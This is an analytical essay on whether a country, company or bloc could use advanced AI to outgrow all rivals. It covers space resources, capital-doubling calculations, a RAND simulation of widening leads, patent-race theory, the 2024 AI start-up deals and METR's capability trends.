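*3 stages of competition for the long term future*, an essay on the governance of space, describes several possible reasons one country or company could outgrow the rest. It considers a Dyson swarm, a huge number of solar collectors orbiting the sun. Machines would mine asteroids to build collectors, which would power more mining, so growth would be slow at first and then very fast. In an earlier design for a swarm built from the planet Mercury, 99% of the material arrives in the last four years of a 31-year project, so a builder who starts slightly earlier can be far ahead near the end.

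Catching up would also become expensive. The essay estimates that the first builder's collectors would cover about 80 times their original area after four years of this feedback. If the first builder had invested $500 million, a rival that started then would have to invest $40 billion to match it. A builder could also place collectors closer to the sun, where they would shade everyone else's. And since the collectors would be only millimetres thick, the first builder might pass the project off as ordinary asteroid mining for some time, though the essay puts the chance of this at about 20%.

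Readers questioned several of these points. One argued that countries with the necessary technology would not let a rival start a year ahead, because the advantage would be so large. Another compared today's space industry to a medieval blacksmith trying to build a modern battery factory, and thought the research needed to close that gap would be far too large to hide. Davidson asked whether space offered any advantage of its own, or only the ordinary effect of accelerating growth, which might produce a decisive lead on Earth first.

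The United States would have a strong position if space became important. In a November 2026 podcast from Forethought, Davidson and Avi Parrack, who studied space and AI there, discussed why SpaceX could give the country about 99% of the world's launch capacity once its large Starship rocket is flying, and whether this could make up for China pulling ahead in industry on Earth. A first mover in space could claim scarce orbits, learn from more attempts, and begin making equipment there instead of launching it from Earth.

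Launch costs limit how soon any of this could happen. Even data centres in orbit, a much simpler project, make economic sense only if Starship cuts launch costs to about $100 per kilogram or less, according to Forethought's *Will we put data centers in space*.

The law offers only partial protection. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids "national appropriation" of space, as the Adam Smith Institute's *Privatize space to boost discovery and alleviate poverty* notes. But American law allows companies to mine asteroids, and *3 stages of competition for the long term future* argues that nothing now prohibits collecting the sun's energy on a scale that would give one actor control.

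### A small country with a six-month lead

Kokotajlo thinks the leader could start with far less than half of the world economy. In the discussion with Davidson he argued that China, or perhaps even Israel, could outgrow everyone else if it entered a very fast software intelligence explosion six months before its rivals. (This is accelerating AI progress that comes from AI systems improving AI software on roughly fixed hardware.)

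In his example, Israel has superintelligent AI and the United States needs another six months to develop it. Israel sells medicines, films, games and software to the rest of the world and spends the income on minerals and other materials. Its AI redesigns factories to build robots, which then build better factories. By the time the United States starts converting factories to make its first robots, Israel already has advanced factories producing them in large numbers. Israel can then stop trading and keep growing alone.

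In this case, Israel would not need a majority because only its growth speeds up at first. But Israel produces roughly 0.5% of world output, so it would need about 7.6 doublings to match everyone else combined. To do that in six months, it would have to double its output every 24 days.

Kokotajlo's example also assumes that nobody attacks Israel or cuts off its trade, although a country that small has to import most of its materials. He conceded that the situation would be unlikely, because the United States has more than ten times as much computing power and would probably catch up quickly. China, with its much larger industry, would need fewer doublings and fewer imports.

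Davidson asked why the winner would be Israel and not the company that owned the AI. He argued that unless the government took over the company, the company would do business wherever it could earn the most, and nearly all of its customers and suppliers would be foreign. Kokotajlo replied that he was imagining the company and the government cooperating closely, but that the company might be able to outgrow the world by itself.

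### The calculation for a single company

Davidson also considers whether one company could outgrow the rest, and finds it unlikely but surprisingly plausible. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI. It might be the first to automate AI research, then use its better software to attract investment and buy up most of the world's AI chips. It would then control nearly all skilled mental work, since AI systems would do far more of it than people.

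The company would still need factories, machines and power plants. Davidson estimates the world's stock of these at about $400 trillion, or four times annual output. Even spending $1 trillion a year, the company could buy only a small fraction of that. It would have to build machines that copy themselves, and overtake the rest of the world before another project matched its AI.

Suppose a project acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months before a rival catches up. If its capital doubles every month, it will have 2⁹ = 512 times as much by then, or $512 trillion, which is more than everyone else combined. The table shows how the result changes with the doubling time, assuming that the rest of the world's capital stays at $400 trillion.

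| Doubling time | Company's capital after nine months | Time needed to reach $400 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $512 trillion | 8.6 months |
| 2 months | $23 trillion | 17 months |
| 4 months | $4.8 trillion | 2.9 years |
| 8 months | $2.2 trillion | 5.8 years |
| 1 year | $1.7 trillion | 8.6 years |

If doubling takes a year, the company ends the nine months with less than half a percent of the world's physical capital. Davidson expects a doubling time of about a year soon after AI becomes able to do all human work, and for that reason at first thought the company was unlikely to succeed. Binder estimates four to eight months for the best present and past production methods, which would also leave the company far short. At these rates, it would have to keep its monopoly for years to outgrow the rest of the world.

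Accelerating growth would make the task easier. If the company's growth rate doubled with every three doublings of its capital, it could start by doubling its capital every 2.4 months and still double it nine times in nine months. Another reader pointed out that the company might not need half of the world's capital, because far better AI could make each of its machines more productive than anyone else's.

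It is easier for a company than for a country to refuse sales that would help competitors catch up, because a government has to stop thousands of separate firms from making them. But the company needs its own government to leave it alone during the whole build-up. Davidson expects officials to have strong reasons to intervene, because so much industry could also produce weapons.

Davidson later judged the company's chances to be better than this calculation suggested. The original version used the speed at which machines could copy themselves when AI first matched human workers. A reader asked why it didn't use a later moment. Davidson had reasoned that if the rest of the world got such AI while it still had more factories than the company, it would build more machines and learn more from building them. Its machines would then improve faster, and the company could never overtake it.

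That reasoning treats experience in production as the main source of better machines. If the company's AI were much more intelligent than anyone else's, it might learn more from each machine it built. Davidson therefore decided the relevant moment was the end of the software intelligence explosion, when the company's AI would be far more capable and rivals could begin to catch up. By then, the company would also have had longer to experiment with robots.

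After building a simple model of this version, Davidson thought the company would most plausibly succeed with a lead of about six months, $250 billion of physical capital and robots that doubled monthly at first and faster later. Growing from $250 billion to $400 trillion in six months takes 10.6 doublings, or one every 17 days on average. Davidson still expected the company to fall short on the economics alone. Kokotajlo, who was more optimistic about the machines, put the chance that superintelligent AI could design and build microscopic self-copying robots within three months at more than 5% but less than 50%. Davidson agreed that it was above 5%.

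## A simulation of when an early lead becomes permanent

A lead widens if an economy's growth rate rises with its size, as in Davidson's equation for countries that outgrow the rest, while the spread of technology narrows it. In a model for RAND, Sytsma combines both effects to work out when a bloc of countries that moves ahead in AI stays ahead. The model assumes that AI can do all human work and reliably does what its operators want.

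### Four gaps between two blocs

The model tracks the gap between a leader and a follower in four things: the quality of their technology, how much AI labour they put to work (deployment), their AI hardware, and their other machines and buildings (capital). Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's. A gap of 0 means the two are equal, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has 100 times as much.

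With x for the technology gap, z for deployment, h for hardware and k for capital, the gap in income per person is

y = 0.3k + 0.7(x + z)

Three equations give the yearly change in the first three gaps:

change in x = φ + λx × x + β × (z or h, whichever is smaller)

change in z = ξ + λz × z + ρ × x − τ × (z − h, if positive)

change in h = ψ + λh × h + μ × y

The table explains the parameters and gives the range that Sytsma tried for each.

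| Parameter | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| λx | Effect of the technology gap on itself: negative if the follower catches up, positive if better AI speeds up the leader's research even more | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | How fast the follower catches up in using AI | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | How fast the follower catches up in hardware | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much the leader learns from using more AI | 0 to 1 |
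| ρ | How much better technology increases the use of AI | 0 to 1 |
| μ | How much extra income adds to hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage holds back the use of AI | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| φ, ξ, ψ | Temporary head start in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 each |

Some of these ranges have a historical basis. The range for λz is based on the spread of smartphones, which took four years to go from 10% to 50% of people. The range for μ runs from roughly today's spending on cloud computing, 0.3% of world output a year, to 10%, a wartime level of spending. Sytsma found no precedent for β and ρ, and tested values ranging from no effect to a very strong one.

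Capital follows one of two rules. Under the fast rule, investors immediately build more machines wherever productivity is higher, so the income gap is x + z. Under the slow rule, the capital gap moves 7% to 12% of the way toward the income gap each year.

### When the gap closes and when it widens

Suppose the leader has equal gaps in technology and deployment, and the follower closes each at a rate of 0.2 a year. If β and ρ are both 0.1, feedback reopens half of what the follower closes, so the gaps shrink at a net rate of 0.1 a year and halve about every seven years. If β and ρ are both 0.3, feedback widens the gaps faster than the follower closes them, and they double about every seven years.

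When there is enough hardware, the general rule is that a lead fades only if

λx + λz < 0 and λx × λz > β × ρ

In the example, λx × λz is 0.04, which is larger than β × ρ in the first case (0.01) and smaller in the second (0.09). The lead can therefore grow even though technology spreads to the follower, if use improves the technology and better technology increases use strongly enough. Sytsma calls this loop the development flywheel. λz is negative throughout the range, so if λx is positive, λx × λz is negative and the lead always grows.

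A hardware shortage breaks this loop, because the leader can't learn from AI it lacks the chips to run. But another loop can replace it, in which the leader spends its extra income on hardware, runs more AI, learns from it and earns still more. With fast capital, the lead grows in this second loop if β × μ exceeds λx × (λh + μ), so the shortage can protect the leader.

The gaps are logarithms, so when a gap doubles, the productivity ratio squares. A leader that is twice as productive becomes four times as productive after one doubling, then 16 times, then 256 times. The difference between the two growth rates also grows with the gap, so a lead that looks modest for years can become enormous within a few more. The equations set no limit on the gap, but Sytsma notes that it would level off at a very large size if catching up became easier as the gap grew.

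The four illustrative cases in the table show the range of outcomes. All have fast capital and the same six-month head start, which by itself would put the leader about 28% ahead in technology, deployment and hardware. The last column shows what the equations imply once the head start has faded.

| Case | Main assumptions | What happens to the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | The follower catches up quickly, feedback is weak and hardware is very scarce | Halves about every 3 years |
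| Stable gap | The follower catches up at a medium pace, feedback is moderate and hardware is scarce | Halves about every 32 years |
| Development flywheel | The follower catches up quickly, but the leader learns a great deal from use | Doubles about every 4.5 years |
| Intelligence explosion | Better AI speeds up the leader's research, and other feedback is weak | Doubles about every 5 years |

In the stable gap case, the gap holds steady only because hardware is scarce. With plenty of chips, the same parameters would make it double about every five years. The flywheel case produces about as much divergence as the intelligence explosion case, even though its AI is no more productive than a person and its technology spreads quickly.

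### What happened in 4,000 runs

Sytsma then ran the model 4,000 times with parameters drawn at random from the ranges. The leader's head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then faded. Each length had 500 runs with fast capital and 500 with slow capital, and each run covered 20 years.

| Head start | Capital | Gap closes | Gap widens but stays below 100-fold | Gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
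| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | Fast | 20.2% | 27.0% | 52.8% |
| 6 months | Slow | 22.2% | 33.0% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | Fast | 20.6% | 22.8% | 56.6% |
| 12 months | Slow | 20.0% | 34.4% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

A 100-fold income gap would be overwhelming. If the two blocs had equal populations and the leader spent a tenth of its income on hardware, the follower would have to spend its entire income for ten years to match what the leader spent in one. The exact threshold makes little difference, since lowering it to 50-fold adds only about one percentage point to the share of runs that reach it.

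A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but did not change how often the gap closed. With fast capital, lengthening the head start from 3 to 24 months raised the share of runs with a 100-fold gap from 45.8% to 62.0%, while the share in which the gap closed stayed near 20%. This is because the equations make a gap's growth depend on the parameters, whatever the size of the lead. The smallest lead eventually grows without limit in one run, while a sevenfold lead disappears in another. The model therefore can't show whether some leads are too large to catch, a possibility suggested by Benhabib and Spiegel's threshold for schooling.

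In the middle group of runs, the leader was on average only about 1.3 times as rich as the follower after 20 years. These runs still count as decisive economic advantage because Sytsma defines the term by a feedback loop that widens the gap, however small the gap is. The advantage can also end if policy or circumstances change the parameters. If "decisive" is taken to mean overwhelming, only the runs in the last column count.

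Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 (96%) had a positive λx, meaning that better AI sped up the leader's research by more than diffusion helped the follower. The loop from income to hardware drove 80 of the others, and the flywheel alone drove only two. A flywheel usually runs into a hardware shortage as AI use grows, and then either the hardware loop takes over or the gap stops widening. Sytsma's summary of the study gives a median time to the 100-fold gap of about 10 years with self-reinforcing technology and about 14.5 years without it. The fastest runs took three years.

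### Intervening after the gap has opened

To test whether a follower could still avoid a 100-fold gap, Sytsma reran the simulations that had reached one, changing their parameters when the gap passed fivefold to represent one of two policies. Full-stack denial restricts the leader's access to advanced chips, slows its research and limits how much of its income it can turn into hardware. Ecosystem containment uses technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table shows how often each policy kept the gap below 100-fold for the rest of the 20 years.

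| Policy | Strength | Technology self-reinforcing | Technology not self-reinforcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Where technology reinforced itself, even strong denial usually only delayed the 100-fold gap, by 1.3 years on average. Starting it much earlier prevented about a quarter of these gaps. By the time a fivefold gap appears, the leader is already growing much faster than the follower. In the intelligence-explosion case above, the leader would be growing about 23 percentage points a year faster (continuously compounded), and the gap would reach 100-fold a little over seven years later.

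Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. The results support this better for self-reinforcing technology than for the other runs. In those other runs, strong denial worked about equally well over a range of early starting points and was still three times as effective as weak denial at a fivefold gap. That column covers only about 80 runs.

The policies do little against self-reinforcing technology partly because they are mild. Strong denial lowers λx by 0.06, in a model where λx can be as high as 0.5. A policy that halved the leader's research feedback might do much better, but it is hard to see how a follower would impose one. Even milder denial works only if the follower controls something the leader can't replace, such as part of the chip supply chain.

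### How the ranges shape the result

Sytsma presents the study as an exploration of what could happen rather than a forecast, so the 39% to 62% range in the table of outcomes is not an estimate of the chance of economic domination. RAND's *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993) describes computer experiments of this kind as a way to reason about very uncertain systems, and warns that people frequently confuse them with prediction.

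The share of runs that reached a 100-fold gap depends mostly on the range chosen for λx. Sytsma drew it evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs (62.5%) had a positive value, which made divergence certain. About 78% of those runs reached a 100-fold gap, compared with about 5% of the remaining 1,500. If only a tenth of the draws had been positive, with the same results within each group, about 13% of all runs would have reached 100-fold instead of 51%. The simulation provides no evidence about what share of draws should be positive.

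The upper limit of 0.50 has a weak basis. It draws on the research behind Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, which finds that AI able to automate its own development would probably improve fast enough to overcome diminishing returns. In Sytsma's calculation, the efficiency of AI software now doubles every six months, a continuous growth rate of 1.4 a year. Automated research quadruples that rate, adding 4.2 a year. Sytsma assumes that half of this increase matters for technology in general and that the leader keeps a quarter of the benefit after diffusion. The result is 0.53, rounded down to 0.50.

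This number is an extra growth rate for the leader, but the model uses it as λx, which multiplies the existing gap. With λx at 0.50, a leader that is 10% ahead gains about 5 percentage points of extra growth a year, and one that is ahead by a factor of ten gains 115 points. The calculation implies about 53 points in both cases, so it doesn't measure how much the leader's extra growth rises with the size of its lead, which is what λx represents.

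Technology may spread faster than the model allows. The fastest diffusion that Sytsma tried, a λx of −0.30, halves a technology gap in about 2.3 years. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a study of how rival countries could agree to pause AI development, uses a rate of about 10.6% a month, which halves the gap in six and a half months. At that rate, a follower that starts six months behind gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's discoveries.

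With diffusion that fast, the gap in Sytsma's flywheel case would slowly close instead of doubling every 4.5 years. The comparison is rough, because Gan measures capability on a different scale. Neither Gan's rate nor Sytsma's range was measured, and Gan's comes from a scenario in which a follower six months behind needs a year to catch a leader that has stopped. But the two differ so much on such an important parameter that the share of decisive outcomes is weak evidence about the actual race.

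Sytsma also leaves out trade, alliances and third countries. If the leader exported products made with AI, the follower would gain too, though it might then have less reason to develop its own. The assumption that people become unnecessary matters less. When Sytsma lets them remain partly necessary, a lead in deployment adds less to income while AI use is still low, but a decisive advantage remains possible.

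### A difference in growth, not fast growth

For one bloc to become 100 times as rich within 20 years as a rival that starts equally rich, it has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster on average, or 26% a year if the rival does not grow. The equations do not include the growth rate that the two blocs share, so the simulation does not directly test whether faster growth makes domination more likely.

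An earlier study, *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), helps show how large 26 points is. It compared an economy whose AI agents work and do research on their own with one that uses AI only as a tool for people. From 2025 to 2045, the economy with agents grew 3.8 points a year faster on average, and 2.6 points faster in the median run. At a steady 3.8-point difference, it would take more than 120 years to become 100 times as large as the other economy. Where AI agents made up at least 90% of researchers, the difference in growth reached 25 points or more by 2045, and in some of the highest runs the economy with agents ended up several orders of magnitude larger.

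The earlier model produced gaps of 100-fold or more within 20 years only in its extreme runs, and always between an economy with autonomous AI and one without it. The economy without it could represent a follower that can't get advanced AI or refuses to use it. A gap that large is much less plausible if the rival has similar systems a few months later, unless both blocs' growth keeps accelerating and the delay doesn't shrink.

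In the equations, faster growth can make a fading lead permanent only if it strengthens the leader's feedback more than it speeds up the follower's catching up. In the earlier example, the follower closes the gaps at 0.2 a year, β and ρ are 0.1, and the lead halves every seven years. If AI made every process ten times as fast, including diffusion, the lead would halve every eight months. The gap would instead double about every ten months if AI made only the feedback ten times as strong and the follower still caught up at the old pace. When everything speeds up equally, more of the gaps that were already widening reach 100-fold within 20 years, but no fading lead becomes permanent.

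## What competitors do when they fall behind: sell, withdraw or keep trading

In the growth models so far, the follower keeps competing however far behind it falls. A real project depends on investors, staff and suppliers, who may leave long before the gap reaches 64-fold or 100-fold. If they do, a moderate lead could become a monopoly even if the leader grows no faster than its rivals.

The leader can absorb a rival by buying the company, hiring its staff or taking over its computing power. A rival can also close because investors and staff give up on a project that they no longer expect to win. Absorption helps the leader more. If three projects have 50, 30 and 20 units of computing power, the leader has about 1.7 times as much as the second. Taking over the third project's computing power raises that ratio to about 2.3, but the ratio doesn't change if the third project closes.

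A government could also absorb a project. According to KatjaGrace's summary of Bostrom's argument, large powers that expected an intelligence explosion might want to monitor or take control of AI projects. A member of the reading group cited Bostrom's point that nationalising the most successful projects is easier than banning all projects. Successful projects hire well-known experts and go to conferences, while a small secret one could escape notice. The same reader thought this would encourage an arms race, because governments would find it easier to outrun small teams than to stop them.

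### When giving up pays

Suppose a project is six months behind its only rival and must spend another $10 billion to finish its AI. The two projects share the market in proportion to their output. The table shows what the follower earns if it stays six months behind and what it earns if it ends up six months ahead.

| Doubling time of output | Size of market | Follower stays behind | Follower overtakes |
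|---|---|---|---|
| 25 years | $40 billion | $19.9 billion | $20.1 billion |
| 1 year | $400 billion | $166 billion | $234 billion |
| 1 month | $400 billion | $6 billion | $394 billion |

In the slow economy, second place earns almost as much as first, so the follower keeps going. If the economy doubles every month, second place no longer covers the $10 billion cost of finishing the AI, but first place is worth so much that a 1% chance of overtaking the leader justifies the expense. If finishing the AI also costs ten times as much, or $100 billion, the follower needs a 24% chance of overtaking.

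When growth is very fast, the follower's decision therefore depends on whether it can still overtake the leader. If the economy doubles every year, which is closer to the better-supported estimates, the follower has little reason to leave at either cost. The example may overstate how well followers do, though. If most customers want only the best AI, the second-best project could earn little even in a slow economy.

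### How small a lead can settle a race

Economists have studied this decision in patent races, where the winner takes the whole prize. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) begins with two firms whose chance of discovery rises with experience. The prize is large enough to cover one firm's research costs, but not both firms' costs if they continue until one succeeds.

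A firm that starts first and keeps working always has more experience than the follower, so it will be the first to reach the point where continuing is worthwhile even against a competitor. The follower can foresee that it will have to quit then, so it quits at once and saves the money. This happens even if the head start is only a day and the follower's chance of making the discovery is nearly as good as the leader's.

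A follower has a reason to stay in the race if it can leapfrog the leader. When research has two stages, a follower may get lucky and finish the first before the leader does, and the former leader may then quit. Secrecy also makes leapfrogging possible, because a follower can catch up before the leader learns what it is doing.

In the model with secrecy, each firm can advance one step per period at low cost, or two steps at more than twice that cost. A firm sees its rival's progress only after the period ends. When few steps remain, the firms behave as follows.

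| Follower's position | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Level | Goes fast | Goes fast |
| One step behind | Varies between fast and slow | Varies between going fast and quitting |
| Two or more steps behind | Goes slowly | Quits |

Suppose the patent is worth $100 million, one step costs $5 million and two steps cost $15 million. The leader is one step from the finish and the follower is two. In the model's solution, the leader goes fast 70% of the time and the follower quits 80% of the time. The follower draws level only if it goes fast while the leader goes slowly, which happens 6% of the time.

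Doubling the prize makes the leader safer here. The leader has more to lose from a tie, so it goes fast more often, 85% of the time. The follower quits 90% of the time, and the chance of a tie falls to 1.5%. Fudenberg and colleagues concluded that a larger prize makes leapfrogging more likely, and it does keep close rivals competing for more of the race. At the last step, however, their equations show that a larger prize makes leapfrogging less likely. The size of the prize makes no difference to a follower two or more steps behind.

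The delay in seeing a rival's progress matters as much as the prize. Halving the delay halves the lead needed to make a follower quit, and with no delay, any lead would make it quit. If research became ten times as fast but the delay stayed the same, each project could make ten times as much progress before its rivals saw it. A follower could then keep competing from further behind, so a leader that hides its progress may give its rivals a reason to continue.

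### Whether followers work less or more

A follower that does not quit may still cut its spending. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) found that the eventual winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. Who wins depends on how much each side values the prize, how patient and efficient it is, and how far it starts from the finish.

*Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers 1987) adds luck to a model of a race. In the model, the leader works harder than the follower, and efforts rise as the gap narrows. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro 1987) finds the same pattern in a two-stage race. In such races, a lead tends to grow even if nobody formally gives up.

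Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, reached a different result by assuming that past research keeps contributing to the chance of success. A leader with a large stock of knowledge can then ease off, and the follower eventually works harder than the leader. Doraszelski thought this fitted real races better. For example, when the start-up Transmeta unveiled a low-power chip in 2000, Intel promised to match the chip's power consumption the next year and announced technologies meant to overtake it.

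An exception is that the follower may work less than the leader early in the race if each addition to knowledge is worth more than the one before. This could be true of AI that speeds up AI research, in which case followers would reduce their effort early, when a lead is easiest to extend.

Laboratory experiments give mixed support to these theories. *Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2001) tested the 1987 model of Harris and Vickers and found that leaders did not invest more than followers who were reasonably close, and that the race did not drift towards monopoly as the gap widened. But *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) used a game based on the work of Fudenberg and colleagues and found results that roughly matched the theory. Players who were level made the most effort, leaders made less and followers made the least. Those who started behind also won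 less often.

In both the models and the experiments, competitors race to a finish line for a prize that goes mostly to one side. A market for AI has no obvious finish line, and many companies can earn money from it at once, so the theory applies best to investors who believe that the first project to reach some level of AI will win nearly everything.

### Selling the technology or keeping it

The number of rivals that survive also depends on what the leader sells them. KatjaGrace doubts that successful projects will face a difficult choice between selling their products and hoarding them to take over the world. She thinks one option will probably be clearly better in each situation, even if outsiders can't tell which. For example, a lone inventor of writing should not have kept it secret to seize power, even though writing might have looked like a good tool for improving writing faster.

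A simple model shows what a leader loses by withdrawing from the market. Suppose an AI's ability is the square root of its hardware multiplied by its software. The AI can write better software itself, but it must earn money to buy hardware. Hardware and software both start at 1, and a year's work at the starting level of ability adds one unit of either.

If the AI splits its work equally between earning money and improving its software, its ability grows exponentially and is 12 times as high after five years. If it stops trading and works only on its software, its ability is 3.5 times as high, because each improvement adds less when the machines stay the same.

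The best division of the AI's work depends on how much hardware and software each matter to its ability. If ability equals hardwareᵃ × softwareᵇ, the AI should in the long run devote a share b / (a + b) of its work to software. That is half when the exponents are equal, but 90% when b is nine times a. Cheaper hardware makes the AI improve faster without changing this share. A project would therefore have little use for customers only if software mattered far more than hardware, as it might during a software intelligence explosion.

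The AI in this model sells its work but not its designs. If a leader licensed its designs as well, anyone with enough money could build an equally good system, and a single winner would be unlikely. If it sold only answers from its own servers, its rivals could stay in business as customers while its lead in software continued to grow. The survival of many AI companies would then be weak evidence of how many could build the best AI.

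War would make selling technology riskier, because the buyer might use it against the seller. Christiano argued in KatjaGrace's reading group that even then, coalitions would share technology and grow until at most a handful of competing factions remained.

### The deals of 2024

Three start-ups that built their own large AI models gave up much of their staff or leadership to bigger companies within five months.

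| Start-up | Announced | Buyer | Who moved | Licence to the start-up's technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | 19 March 2024 | Microsoft | Almost the whole team, including two co-founders | Non-exclusive |
| Adept | 28 June 2024 | Amazon | About two-thirds of the staff, including the chief executive | Non-exclusive, fee undisclosed |
| Character.AI | 2 August 2024 | Google | Two co-founders | Non-exclusive, amount undisclosed |

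Each start-up continued as a separate company, so none of these deals was an ordinary takeover. Tech Monitor puts the value of Microsoft's deal with Inflection, which made a chatbot called Pi, at $650 million. According to Fortune (2024), Microsoft said the payment was necessary to compensate Inflection's investors and prevent lawsuits over trade secrets. Microsoft denied choosing this structure to stop competition regulators from blocking the deal.

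Inflection's technology was not far behind. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigated the deal, and its *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) cites test results for Inflection's models comparable to those of many competitors. The models also cost less to train and run than those of some leading companies. But Inflection's chatbot, Pi, ranked tenth among 14 chatbots by British web visits. Microsoft argued that so few users were unlikely to bring in enough subscription income to pay for developing new models.

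Adept, which built AI to operate office software, similarly found the cost of building its own models unsustainable without new funding and explored a sale to several companies, including Meta, according to *Amazon Onboards Adept*. GeekWire quotes Adept as saying that continuing would have required "significant attention on fundraising" at the expense of its product.

Character.AI gave a different reason for changing course. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2024), the company said it had once needed to train its own models, but many more were now available from others. It planned to rely more on those models and spend its own resources on adapting them and on its product. The spread of the technology therefore reduced Character.AI's need to compete in building it.

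Cost therefore explains these exits better than the speed of progress does. No company said that a leader was improving too fast to catch, though companies that leave have reasons not to say so. Speed still mattered indirectly. The CMA pointed out that AI technology can quickly become obsolete without continued development, so a start-up cannot stop spending and rely on its existing model. Faster progress would make each model obsolete sooner, and companies without a large income would run out of money first.

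The deals did not concentrate AI in one project, because three different companies made them. Amazon was itself trying to catch up. The Star's *Amazon lures cofounders from startup Adept to bolster AI efforts* (2024) reported that the company was training a large model it hoped could rival OpenAI's and Google's. When a large follower absorbs a small one, the number of projects falls, but the larger one may get closer to the leader.

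### How far competition law protects rivals

Regulators took the view that merger law can cover hiring. The CMA ruled that a team and its know-how can count as a business even if the buyer acquires nothing else. According to the law firm Bird & Bird, the European Commission reached a similar view of the Inflection deal, but a court ruling in another case, Illumina/Grail, then disrupted its investigation. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an investigation into the same deal. In a letter published by Senator Wyden's office, senators urged the FTC and the Department of Justice to examine Amazon's deal with Adept as well. Reuters' *Google signs licencing deal with Character.AI* (2024) noted that regulators were also examining such deals when Google signed with Character.AI.

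The CMA nevertheless cleared the Inflection deal because Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter. Rivals could easily copy its features, and Microsoft's internal documents rarely mentioned it. On the same reasoning, regulators would probably block a merger of the two strongest AI companies, but they can let leaders absorb projects that have fallen behind. If faster growth turned strong rivals into weak ones, merger law would block fewer of these deals.

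The CMA also took five and a half months from the announcement to reach its decision, and the staff had already moved by then. If output were doubling every month, it would have grown more than 40-fold in that time.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

A project might also leave the race voluntarily. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. The details would be settled case by case, but the charter gives a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years as a typical trigger.

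OpenAI made this promise because it feared that the last stage of development would become a race without enough time for safety precautions, not because of cost. Keeping the promise would slow the race, but it would also combine the two projects' staff and computing power under one leader. A two-year trigger would take effect before most of the growth that could widen the gap between them.

OpenAI's newer principles, from April 2026, do not mention stepping aside. Euronews (2026) reported that in them the company acknowledges how much its influence has grown in recent years and promises to be open about any changes to its principles. The original promise to step aside was still on OpenAI's website after the new principles appeared, so the company has not clearly withdrawn it.

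Even if the promise still holds, OpenAI would decide whether another project was close enough to success and committed enough to safety. It could doubt either and keep competing, which its investors would have strong reasons to want, so a rival should not count on its help.

### Why a follower might stay

Some backers will pay for a project that ordinary investors would abandon. In Harris and Vickers's 1985 model, a competitor that values the prize more can win from further behind. A government might fund a project that would never make a profit because it wants its own advanced AI for defence, or to avoid depending on a foreign supplier. A large technology company might do the same to protect its other businesses. With enough such backers, several projects would stay in the race even if the leader were far enough ahead to drive out a start-up.

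Followers can also gain from the leader's work. In the game that Kassab and Xie tested, a player who invests gets an extra step of progress whenever the other player invests too. Players who received this bonus in one round invested significantly more in the next. But a player who invests nothing gets no bonus, so a project that stops its own research may lose the ability to learn from others.

Buying the leader's AI is a cheaper way for a follower to stay in business than training its own models, and it can help the follower earn money or speed up its research. But a follower that stops training its own models is vulnerable if the leader raises prices or refuses to sell. Unless it could switch to another supplier, it would have to rebuild its research team and start training again while the leader continued to advance.

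## What the AI race so far shows about leads

Several AI companies that trail the leaders have kept training their own models, and independent testers have measured how far behind they are. AI has begun to improve faster over the same period, so the race is a small-scale test of whether the trailing companies' delays shrink when progress speeds up.

### The growing value of a month

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tracks the time horizon of AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. In March 2025 METR reported that the horizon was doubling about every seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 it was doubling about every 3.6 months.

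As with the output of economies, a follower that is one doubling time behind has half as long a horizon as the leader.

| Time lead | Ratio of horizons, 7-month doubling | Ratio of horizons, 3.6-month doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 4 months | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 8 months | 2.2 | 4.7 |

A six-month lead therefore now amounts to a 3.2-fold gap, up from 1.8-fold. To keep the gap at 1.8-fold, the lead would have had to shrink to about three months.

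The faster pace does not seem to be caused by METR's method. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the calculation to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The horizons are much less certain, and could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of an earlier METR update, put growth at tenfold a year, which is also a doubling every 3.6 months. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, but METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet.

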